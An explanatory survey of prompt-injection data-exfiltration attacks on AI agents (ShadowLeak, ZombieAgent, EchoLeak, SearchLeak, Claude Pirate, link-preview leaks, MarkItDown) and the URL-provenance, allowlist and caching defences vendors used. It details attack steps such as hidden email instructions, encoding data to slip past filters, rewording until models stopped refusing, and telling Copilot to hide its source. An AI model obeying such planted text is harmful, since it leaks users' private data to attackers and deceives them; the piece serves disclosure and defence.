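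The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a large improvement if the tests were equally hard. However, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and the result applies only to attacks like those tested.

The attacker's skill also matters. In OpenAI's tests against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. A test with weak attackers can therefore make a model look safe. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that recorded no successful attacks in 72 scenarios. One researcher's targeted attack then succeeded 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

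The small models trained to check their actions also did worse when attackers kept rewriting their injections. With around 250 tries, attackers succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an untrained model, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary tasks.

### What a low rate means when emails are cheap

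Suppose a single hostile email has a probability p of hijacking Mara's assistant. If every attempt were independent, the probability that at least one of n emails succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.2%, this passes one half after about 350 emails and reaches 86% after 1,000. Sending them costs the attacker almost nothing.

Measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks hijacked a 2025 model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The difference is probably because some scenarios fall almost at once while others withstand many attempts. The formula therefore overstates the risk to one well-protected inbox, although 63% is still high.

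An attacker can also email many people once each instead of emailing Mara many times. The expected number of hijacked assistants is then the number of recipients multiplied by p, whether or not the attempts are independent. If 100,000 recipients' assistants all read the email, a success rate of 0.2% gives an expected 200 hijacked assistants.

That estimate could be too high or too low. The attacks in Gray Swan's collection come from people competing to write good ones, so an average spammer would do worse, and an email provider that notices thousands of copies of one message can block it. But 0.2% is an average over many attacks. It could mean that every attack works once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 works every time. In the second case, an attacker with access to the same assistant can test his emails first and send only the one that works, so his success rate could be much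 higher than 0.2%.

Willison (2026) discusses an email assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and held a secret for people to try to extract. Its prompt contained rules against revealing credentials or running code in response to anything in an email, and about 6,000 attempts failed. It's unclear how much the rules contributed, since the assistant wasn't tested without them. In the eBay experiment, two-thirds of the attacks still got through despite similar wording.

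If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%. At that rate, an attack sent to 100,000 recipients would hijack about 50 assistants. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

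## ChatGPT and Claude: rules about which URLs an assistant may open

Because training doesn't stop every planted instruction, OpenAI and Anthropic also limit which URLs an assistant's browsing tool may open, using rules that ordinary code can enforce whatever the model outputs. Most of these are provenance rules, which accept a URL based on where it came from rather than what it looks like. For example, code might check whether the URL appeared in the user's message or in a search result.

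The rules are mainly meant to stop exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place where an attacker can read it. As in the eBay experiment, the data can be inside a URL that the agent requests. Researchers bypassed several versions of the rules in 2025 and 2026.

### ShadowLeak: mailbox data inside a URL

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents and then writes a report. A user can connect it to a Gmail account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers used this combination to take data from a test inbox with a single email.

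The email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring. It contained instructions to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the inbox and look him up at a URL on the attacker's server, with those details at the end of the URL. An attacker could hide these instructions from a human reader with tiny or white-on-white text. When the user asked Deep Research for a report on the day's mail, the agent read the email and opened the URL, which sent the name and address to the attacker.

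At first, the agent refused plain requests to send the data, and it once searched the web for the suspicious URL instead of opening it. The researchers then found wording that made it open the page, but it often left out the personal data. Finally, they told it to encode the data, claiming this was for security. The model encoded the name and address before passing them to the software that sends requests, so that software had no recognisable personal data to block.

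Radware says the attack then worked in every repeated test. OpenAI's later post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces much of the same email and reports a 50% success rate with the same user request. Radware had several versions of the email, which may explain the difference.

The request left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not have detected it. Earlier leaks of this kind depended on the assistant displaying an image on the user's screen, with the data in the image's URL. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting the image problem to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a check on URLs that December. Rehberger later found ways around the check and discovered that the macOS and iOS apps lacked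 it. Radware's researchers observed no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open.

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI repaired it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### ZombieAgent: one ready-made URL per character

OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from altering URLs. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that ChatGPT could now open a URL only exactly as it found it, and refused to add anything even when explicitly told to. This rule would stop ShadowLeak, because the agent in that attack had to complete the URL by adding the name and address.

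Zvika Babo, one of the researchers behind ShadowLeak, found a method that didn't require ChatGPT to add anything to a URL. His email contained a complete URL for each letter, each digit and the space, 37 in all, on a server he controlled. In the email, he told ChatGPT to find some private data and open the URLs that spelled it. To send the name "Mara", for example, ChatGPT would open the URLs for m, a, r and a. None of these URLs contained private data, and ChatGPT would open each one exactly as it appeared in the email. The attacker could then read the name from the order of the requests in the server's log.

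Babo also made a separate URL for each character in each position, such as one for "a in first place" and another for "a in second place", to preserve the order of the characters. With ten positions, this takes 260 URLs for the letters and 100 for the digits.

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT's memory, the notes about a user that it keeps between conversations. ChatGPT would not open a URL that an attacker had placed in memory, and it could not use memory in a conversation where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail. Babo found that it could still use memory first and a connected service afterwards. He wrote a file that made ChatGPT save an instruction to read a certain email before every answer. The saved instruction contained no URL, so the rule against opening URLs from memory didn't apply, and ChatGPT then found the URLs in the email. After a user had shared the file once,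 the attack continued in later conversations.

Babo reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware published its account on 8 January 2026. A press report from that month, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, describes the fix as another provenance rule, under which ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link meets a condition such as appearing in a well-known public index.

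### OpenAI's public-index rule

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI published a general version of this rule. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A crawler, which is a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open a URL automatically, the system looks for that exact URL in the crawler's records.
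3. If the URL is there, ChatGPT opens it.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

OpenAI reasons that a URL that already exists on the public web, independently of any conversation, is much less likely to contain a particular user's data. A URL ending in an employee's encoded name and address would fail this test unless somebody had already published it. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also treats a URL that the user enters as safe for the rest of the chat.

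OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and decided it wasn't enough. If a check covers only the first domain, an attacker can sometimes use a redirect on a trusted site to send the agent to their own server. A strict list would also cause frequent false alarms, which OpenAI expects would train users to click through warnings without thinking.

Redirects are less of a problem under the public-index rule. An attacker can still make an indexed URL redirect the agent to another server, but the indexed URL was fixed before the conversation began, and the redirect doesn't add anything the agent learned from the user.

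The rule can allow hostile pages as well as harmless ones, because a crawler records both. OpenAI therefore claims only that the rule prevents the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It doesn't promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. OpenAI treats the rule as one layer of defence, along with training and monitoring.

In March 2026, OpenAI called the mechanism Safe Url and said it also covers bookmarks and page visits in Atlas, the company's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. Rehberger warns that some OpenAI developers may be unaware of the protection or fail to use it, which is a reasonable worry given his experience with the phone and desktop apps.

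*Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, a paper from OpenAI, gives the technical details. According to Rehberger, it acknowledges that an attacker can still use a separate URL for each letter if all of those URLs are in the index, a trick he described in 2023. He thinks anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for the letters and digits. The planted text would then have to specify which page stands for which character. The index rule makes ZombieAgent's method harder to set up, but data can still leak through the choice of URLs the model opens.

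### Claude's rule and the July 2026 flaw

Anthropic took a different approach in September 2025, when it launched a tool called web_fetch for its Claude models. It kept no list of public URLs. Instead, Claude could open a URL only if the URL had already appeared in the conversation. In its documentation from before July 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the company listed the accepted sources:

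- messages from the user;
- results from client-side tools, which the developer's own software runs, such as a tool for reading mail;
- results from earlier web searches or web fetches.

Code can enforce this rule by comparing strings. If Claude follows a hostile page's instruction to add the user's recent answers to a URL and open it, the request still fails because the finished URL has not appeared before. Willison (2025) liked the idea but had hoped for a stricter version that accepted only URLs from the user's prompts. Anthropic warned of "residual risk" and advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive.

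Fetched pages were the weak point, since the owner of a website can put any links on it and generate new ones for each visit. Ayush Paul used this in July 2026 to extract personal details from Claude's chat product, which remembers a user's earlier conversations. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes the method, and the blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, gives further details. The attack had four stages:

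1. Claude opened a page on Paul's site, which posed as the website of a coffee shop. The site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so someone checking it in a browser would have seen nothing wrong.
2. The text said that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by giving their user's name. For this they had to find the user's profile by browsing an alphabetical directory.
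3. Claude opened the link for the first letter of the name. The next page offered links for the second letter, and Claude was free to open any of them because they came from a page it had fetched.
4. Claude repeated this until it had spelled out the name, and it gave away further details in the same way.

Paul's server received the user's name, home city and employer even though Claude never composed a URL. Claude's memory didn't state the city, but according to dyb, Claude inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. A user who reviews the stored notes and deletes the sensitive ones could therefore miss details that the model can infer from the rest.

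Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the vulnerability by removing web_fetch's ability to follow links found in pages it had fetched.

### What developers can still leave open

Anthropic also offers web_fetch to developers who build their own agents on Claude, with a looser rule. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a recent Chinese edition of the documentation whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, agents can still open links from earlier fetches by default, so they can follow nested links like Paul's. A newer setting, url_sources, lets a developer switch off any source of URLs or restrict sources to particular tools. Excluding web_fetch results gives an agent the same restriction that Anthropic applied after Paul's demonstration.

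By default, web_fetch may also open URLs that appear in the results of the developer's own tools, even when a tool merely repeats something that Claude wrote. If an agent has a tool that runs code, for example, Claude could write a program that prints a URL containing private data. The URL would then appear in the tool's result, so web_fetch would be allowed to open it. An error message that quotes Claude's input can have the same effect. Anthropic points this out in the documentation and shows developers how to exclude such tools. Unless they do, Claude can again compose URLs and send far more data in each request than Paul could get through one letter at a time.

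A mail reader is often a client-side tool as well. If Mara's assistant uses these defaults, it can open the link in the library's newsletter, as she wants, but it can also open any of 37 links in a hostile email. The model may refuse to use those links to spell out her data, but the rule doesn't prevent it from doing so.

A user message may contain a URL that the user didn't choose. The user might paste a stranger's email into the chat, or a developer's program might insert a retrieved document into the message it sends on the user's behalf. The code can check where the text arrived, but that doesn't always show who wrote it.

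The current tool also refuses URLs longer than 250 characters and URLs that seem to contain an API key or a password, unless that credential was in the system prompt or in the text of a user message. These checks catch some attempts to send a secret in one piece, but they don't block a request for a page that stands for a single letter.

### How much a choice of URL can carry

Suppose an attacker has N URLs that the rule permits, and the agent opens one of them. The attacker learns which one it was, and this choice carries at most log₂ N bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.) A series of k fetches has Nᵏ possible sequences, so it carries at most

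k × log₂ N bits.

A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so it contains up to 10 × log₂ 10, or about 33.2, bits of information. Dividing 33.2 by log₂ N and rounding up gives the fewest fetches that can transmit any such phone number.

| Permitted URLs | Most bits per fetch | Fetches needed for ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 37 | 5.21 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 4 |

ZombieAgent didn't reach this limit. It used one fetch per character, so a ten-digit number took ten fetches even though the email also offered URLs for letters. To send the number in seven fetches, the model would have to convert it to base 37, which it might get wrong. With 1,000 URLs the conversion is easy, because each URL can stand for three digits. Rehberger similarly suggests that an attacker could assign thousands of URLs to a larger vocabulary.

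For Paul's attack, dyb counts 27 links on each page, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, which gives 4.75 bits per fetch. Spelling the name, employer and city took roughly 30 fetches, which could carry about 143 bits. The details probably contained less information than that, since names and cities are partly predictable. An attacker could exploit this by offering links for 1,000 common surnames. For many users, a single fetch would then reveal the surname.

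These are small amounts compared with what an agent can send when it may write its own URLs. If the agent can choose 200 of the 250 permitted characters, and each can take 64 values, one request carries 1,200 bits. Sending the same amount by choosing among 37 URLs would take 231 fetches. An uncompressed ten-kilobyte document, which is 80,000 bits, would take about 8,000 fetches even with 1,000 URLs. Provenance rules therefore protect long documents quite well against theft.

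They protect short secrets much less well. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so two fetches, each chosen from 1,000 URLs, can carry it. Sometimes an attacker needs only one bit. If the printer supplier wants to know whether Mara's employer has received a cheaper offer, he can include an instruction in his email for the assistant to open one page for yes and another for no, or to open a single page only if the answer is yes.

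The formula covers only which URLs the agent opens and in what order. Dyb points out that the timing and number of requests can also carry information. These are covert channels, which carry information though nobody designed them to. Dyb traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Lampson. An attacker can combine several of these channels, so the agent may still leak information after one is closed.

Limiting the number of fetches helps more than limiting the number of URLs, because doubling the fetches doubles the capacity, while doubling the URLs adds only one bit per fetch. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of fetches, though there's no cap by default. A cap of five, as in one of its examples, would have limited Paul's 27-link pages to 23.8 bits, or about five letters. With 1,000 links per page, five fetches could carry 49.8 bits, which is still enough for the phone number. In the current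 version, the cap applies to each turn, so a longer conversation can leak more.

### Caching pages and limiting repeat visits

Rehberger proposes two ways to weaken the channel. The assistant could cache each page for a few minutes, so that the site receives only the first request in that time, or it could refuse to open the same URL twice in one session. He hadn't tested whether OpenAI already did either.

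Both would disrupt the simplest attack. An agent spelling "Mara" would request the pages for m, a and r, but the server would never receive the second a. If the requests also arrived out of order, which Rehberger mentions as another difficulty for attackers, the three letters could be scrambled.

But some attack variants from 2025 and 2026 don't repeat a URL. Babo's variant has a separate URL for each character in each position, so "a in second place" and "a in fourth place" have different addresses. For a ten-digit number, the attacker needs 100 URLs instead of ten. In Paul's attack, each URL contained all the letters so far, so every step led to a new address and neither proposal would have stopped it.

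A more efficient code would survive the restriction too. If the agent can open each of N URLs only once, k fetches have

N × (N − 1) × … × (N − k + 1)

possible sequences. With ten URLs, opening all of them gives 3,628,800 sequences, or 21.8 bits, which is too few for a ten-digit number. With 37 URLs, however, seven fetches still give about 52 billion sequences, and the number has only ten billion possible values. The minimum therefore stays at seven, and with 1,000 URLs it stays at four. Even if the order were completely unreliable, the attacker would learn which URLs the agent had opened. A set of 34 URLs has about 17 billion subsets, so that would also be enough. The model would have to follow a more complicated code in these cases, which probably gives some protection in practice.

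Caching would be much more effective if the assistant read only copies that a crawler had saved in advance. A user's conversation would then cause no new request to the site, so the attacker would have nothing to observe. But users would get out-of-date pages, which already happens with shorter-lived caches. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a user who asked about limits in the messaging service Slack. Claude kept giving limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, while Slack's page listed 201 and 20,000. The most likely cause was an old cached copy. Anthropic's tool uses cached pages by default, but developers can switch this off when fresh information matters.

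### What each rule guarantees and what it costs

| Rule | What it prevents | What can still leak | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT after ShadowLeak | Adding data to a URL | Choices among ready-made URLs in an email | Pages that the agent could reach only by altering a URL |
| ChatGPT with the public index | Quietly opening a URL written for one user | Choices among indexed URLs | Automatic access to new, private or personalised pages |
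| Claude for developers, default settings | Opening a URL that Claude composed, unless a tool repeats it | Choices among links in tool results and fetched pages | Pages whose address Claude knows but hasn't seen in the conversation |
| Claude's chat product since July 2026 | Following links that a hostile page supplies | Choices among URLs from searches | Links from one page to the next |

OpenAI's rule works better against attacks like Paul's. His site could create each new page when Claude requested it, but under the index rule a crawler must already have found the page. To cover every ten-character name, a directory with 27 links per page would need 27¹⁰ final pages, or about 206 trillion. An attacker is therefore limited to flat collections of pages, each standing for a character or a word.

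Claude's chat rule now also depends on an index, though less directly, because a URL that the user hasn't supplied must come from a search. An attacker with many pages in the search engine could in principle still extract data by letting each page stand for a character and having Claude open them in order. The attacker would first have to get Claude to find each page by searching, which makes the attack slower and less reliable.

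The two rules fail differently in ordinary use. The library's newsletter might give each recipient a different version of the link so that the library can count who clicked. No crawler would have seen Mara's version, so ChatGPT would warn her or look for the opening hours elsewhere. The warning would be accurate, since opening such a link does give the library information about her. Claude's default rule for developers would allow the link without a warning because it came from the mail tool. But if the newsletter's page only linked to another page with the hours, Claude's stricter chat rule would keep Claude from following that link, and Mara would have to supply the second URL or have Claude search for it.

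Dyb considers this a serious loss, because an agent that can't follow links can't read documentation or articles spread over several pages. He suggests allowing it to follow links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation. This would protect Mara from sites that Claude finds on its own, but not from a hostile site that she asks it to open.

He also suggests watching for the pattern in Paul's attack, a quick series of requests to one site with each path one character longer than the last. Such a detector needs few resources, and dyb's extra conditions on speed and path length should reduce false alarms from ordinary multi-page articles. It would still miss an attacker who gave the pages unrelated names.

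A cap on fetches works whatever the pages are called. It would complement the public-index rule well by limiting how much data can leak through fetches of indexed pages. It suits an assistant that looks up opening hours better than Deep Research, which may need to read dozens of pages for one report. With 1,000 indexed URLs and a cap of 50 fetches, an attacker could still receive almost 500 bits, enough for several phone numbers and a home address.

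## Data sent through services that were already trusted

The rules for ChatGPT and Claude apply to URLs that the assistant's own browsing tool opens. An assistant can also write a URL into its answer, and another program, such as the user's browser, may then request it. In January 2025, the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email could take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot this way. The team named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

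### EchoLeak: from an email to Copilot's context

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about an organisation's material. When an employee asks a question, software searches her mailbox, files, internal sites and chats, and copies relevant passages into the model's context. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and the search covers those emails too.

The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injections. The team wrote the email's instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*).

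Copilot's search also had to find the email. Many such systems convert each passage to a list of numbers and retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, so an email on one topic matches only questions about that topic. The team therefore wrote a long email with headings on subjects such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each one. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics.

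The instructions were to build a web address from the most sensitive information in the context. Ravia compares this to a Unix program with few privileges that reaches files it couldn't open itself by using another program that always runs with its owner's privileges. Hardy's user used the compiler in much the same way.

People call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything or even open the email. But she does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), which is based on public reports, assumes that she uses Copilot at least occasionally.

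### From the answer to the attacker's server

Copilot now had to deliver the data, and the team got past three obstacles in turn:

1. Copilot's software removed links to outside sites from its answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text, but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. The user still had to click the link.
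2. The team therefore had Copilot write an image instead, using the same variant. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, so nobody had to click.
3. The browser refused to contact the attacker's server because of Copilot's content security policy, in which a web page lists the hosts that the browser may load images from. But the list included Microsoft services that fetch any web address they receive. The team put the attacker's address, with the data in it, inside a request to one of these, which belonged to Microsoft Teams. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

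An earlier version of the attack used a SharePoint service, but it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. In the email, the attacker also asked the reader not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't name it as a source in its answer.

In the eBay experiment, an allowlist blocked every request because the attacker's server wasn't on it. Copilot's browser page also had an allowlist, and the browser followed it correctly, but the list didn't apply to what the Teams service did next.

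According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made initial changes in April 2025 and deployed the full fix on its own servers in May. It published the vulnerability on 11 June, the same day as Aim Labs, and customers didn't have to do anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists no known exploitation.

The record doesn't describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes images and links written in the overlooked notation from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some settings. Neither change would affect which hosts the browser may contact.

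### SearchLeak: the same last step a year later

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824). The attack began with a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own site. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as an instruction. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot searched her mailbox, and its response included an image whose address contained the title of an email. Email titles can be valuable because some services put login codes in them.

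Microsoft had a safeguard that made the browser show any HTML in an answer as plain text. It took effect only once the answer was complete, but the browser rendered the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted hosts. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it receives so that it can analyse them, and it fetched this one from the attacker's server.

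SearchLeak starts with a click, whereas EchoLeak started with a planted email, but both end by sending data out through a service that was already trusted. The list of permitted hosts that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Whatever Microsoft did about Teams, it evidently left at least one other service on the list that would pass data to an outsider.

Varonis classifies the Bing step as SSRF, although the attacker wanted to use Bing because it was on an allowlist, not to gain access to a private network.

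Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), confirms that the flaw has been fully mitigated and records no exploitation. It calls the flaw a command injection and does not mention images or Bing, so the account of the mechanism comes only from Varonis. In August, Microsoft announced that it had fixed another data leak, in the web version of Copilot, and again did not describe how the data got out.

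Microsoft gave SearchLeak a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The click explains only part of the difference. Microsoft also judged that EchoLeak affected systems beyond the vulnerable one, but not that SearchLeak did, although both attacks ended with another Microsoft service contacting the attacker. The US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5 without that factor. The database's ratings for EchoLeak differ from Microsoft's for SearchLeak only on whether the victim has to do something.

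### A permitted host and somebody else's account

An attacker who can open an account at a permitted host doesn't need a service that forwards requests. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger describes how he used this method with Claude in October 2025.

Claude can write code and run it in a sandbox. Under the default network setting, the code could contact only a short list of domains, intended mainly for installing software packages. The first entry was Anthropic's API, which developers' programs use to access Claude. Developers can also upload files to the API, and each request includes an API key that identifies the account.

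Rehberger wrote a document with hidden instructions and had a test user ask Claude to analyse it. Claude looked up the user's last conversation, saved it as a file and ran code that used the attacker's API key to upload the file to the attacker's account. After this first success, Claude often refused, apparently because an API key in a document looked suspicious, until Rehberger found a less conspicuous way to present the code.

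Each upload could hold 30 megabytes, far more than an attacker could extract through a choice among ready-made URLs.

Suppose Mara asks Claude to upload a sales report to her Anthropic account, and on another day a document from the printer supplier causes Claude to upload the same report to the supplier's Anthropic account.

| Part of the request | Mara's upload | The supplier's upload |
|---|---|---|
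| Host | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Full URL | The address for uploads | The address for uploads |
| Content | Sales report | Sales report |
| API key | Mara's | The supplier's |
| Account that receives the report | Mara's | The supplier's |

A host name identifies whose computers receive a request but not which customer's account, because all of Anthropic's customers use the same host and the API key determines where the file goes. Even a check on the full URL would give the same result for uploads made with different keys.

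Anthropic's server also allows the upload, because it checks whether the owner of the key may store files in that account, and the supplier may. Unlike Hardy's user, who had no right to write to the billing file, the supplier is allowed to write to the destination. He has no right to read the report, so the attack relies on Claude's access to it. Neither the sandbox nor the server checks whether Mara's report may go into his account.

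Other hosts shared by many customers have the same weakness. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* gives Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud storage as examples, and recommends that an allowlist specify the path and resource owner as well as the host. Rehberger suspected that other domains on Claude's list would also allow such uploads.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, treating it as a model safety issue. On 30 October the company confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report.

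In January 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same upload worked there. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* calls the underlying flaw known but unresolved. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*, the attacker's instructions were in tiny white text in a document the user had added to extend Claude's abilities. Claude uploaded the largest file available without asking for approval.

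TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files. That reduces what an attacker can take, but wouldn't by itself stop uploads to a stranger's account. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has since blocked those uploads.

### Links that the messaging app opens

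Many people now use agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps usually fetch the page to show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a chatbot with access to private data could leak it this way.

In February 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated the attack in *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*. Planted text gets the agent to include a link in its reply, with private data at the end of the URL. If the app previews links, it requests the page automatically, without the user having to click, and the attacker reads the data in his server's log.

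The agent only has to write text, so it doesn't need a tool for fetching pages. Even if Mara's assistant could only read her mail and answer her on Telegram, an email from an attacker could still make it leak data.

OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable in its default Telegram configuration. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with agents built in Copilot Studio. PromptArmor set up a website where people can test their own combination of agent and app. The site relies on users to report which agent they tested, so its results can show that a combination is vulnerable but not how common the problem is.

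Email can have the same effect. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of these messages could make the mail program load images from an attacker's server, even though the user was the only recipient.

The image's address could contain a link that lets anyone who has it download a file from OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. Such a link is a capability in Hardy's sense. Because a short link can give access to a whole document, limiting how many bits an agent can send is much less useful against this attack. It isn't clear whether Microsoft has since changed how Copilot Cowork handles these messages.

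### The second deputy

In EchoLeak, two programs act as deputies for the attacker. Copilot, which can read the mailbox but can't contact the attacker's server, puts the data in a URL. The Teams service has no access to the mailbox, but it can contact the server, and it requests the URL without any indication of who chose the address.

| Case | What the agent does | Who delivers the data | What a check on the agent's own requests finds |
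|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Writes an image address | Teams service | No request |
| SearchLeak | Writes an image address | Bing | No request |
| Link previews | Writes a link | Messaging app | No request |
| Claude's sandbox | Uploads a file | Anthropic's API | An approved host |

The upload from Claude's sandbox fits the confused deputy pattern less neatly, because the API key correctly identifies the attacker as the one making the request. But the API still completes the delivery after the network check has approved the host.

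Checks can also miss requests within a single product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that Cowork's network controls don't cover its web search and web fetch tools. A company that restricts the sandbox to a few domains could easily assume the restriction applies to everything the agent does.

A provenance rule that also covered images in the answer would have stopped EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because Copilot composed the image URLs itself and they had not appeared anywhere before. An attacker could still get around such a rule by supplying a ready-made image URL for each letter, as ZombieAgent did with pages.

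### Closing the route

The simplest fix is to stop displaying images from the model. trackr.live reports that Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, once had no content security policy, and that Google's immediate fix was to show image code as text. This prevents all leaks through images, but it also removes images that users want.

A service that still allows images in its answers has to check what each permitted host does. Varonis recommends checking allowlists for any service that fetches URLs supplied by others, and sanitizing an answer before the browser displays any of it. Monitoring the browser helps only partly because, as trackr.live points out, the browser's reports may include the request to Bing but can't include Bing's own request to the attacker.

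Reddy and Gujral also suggest loading images only through a proxy that requires a signed address with an expiry time. An address that the model made up would have no valid signature, unless the application automatically signs whatever the model writes. They rate this proxy and a strict content security policy as effective against EchoLeak, but consider it insufficient to label outside text. These ratings are judgements, since they ran no experiments. A content security policy is strict enough only if it excludes services like the one in Teams.

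OpenClaw users can already switch off link previews for Telegram, and a program that posts to Slack can switch them off for its own messages without affecting previews of links that people send each other. But someone has to know about the risk and change the setting. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer separate preview settings for individual chats, so that a chat with an agent could be made safe without changing the others.

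Rehberger proposes that Claude's sandbox should allow contact only with the logged-in user's account. Software outside the sandbox could enforce this by replacing any API key in a request to Anthropic with the user's own. An uploaded file would then end up in Mara's account even if Claude followed the supplier's instructions exactly. The same rule would be harder to apply to GitHub, which is also on the list, because programmers often have good reason to send work to a colleague's account.

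## Fetch tools that reach internal addresses and attach credentials

In the attacks on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, the assistant already had the private data and the attacker needed a way to get it out. An attacker can also use an agent's fetch tool to reach things that he can't reach himself. Besides the host's network position and any credentials that the tool attaches, he can exploit the range of URI schemes that the tool's software library supports. (A URI is the general form of a URL, and its scheme, the part before the first colon, indicates how to obtain the resource. Some schemes lead to web pages and others to local files.)

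### MarkItDown: one argument for web pages, internal services and files

Microsoft's MarkItDown converts documents into Markdown for language models to read. Its MCP server gives agents one tool, which takes a URI and returns the converted text. Glama's *MarkItDown-MCP*, a copy of Microsoft's documentation, lists four accepted schemes: http, https, file and data. A data URI contains the document itself, so it doesn't give access to anything new.

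Suppose Mara's assistant runs this tool on her work laptop. The same argument could specify the library's web page, a staff directory on her employer's internal site, or a file in her home directory. The tool fetches both pages in the same way, but it can reach the staff directory only because the laptop is inside the company's network.

The tool needs no network to read the file. OX Security's *MarkItDown MCP Exposes Developer Machines to File Theft* describes how the code checks whether the URI starts with "file:", extracts the path, opens the file and returns its contents. Only the operating system checks whether to allow this, based on the permissions of the account that runs the tool.

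In January 2026, the security company BlueRock disclosed the problem under the name MCP fURI. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) describes BlueRock's main example, in which MarkItDown runs on a machine rented from Amazon and fetches that machine's cloud credentials from an internal metadata service. MarkItDown attaches no credential to this request. The older version of the service gives credentials to any program on the machine that requests them, so the attacker needs only the tool's network position. Amazon's newer version requires an extra step that an ordinary fetch tool doesn't perform.

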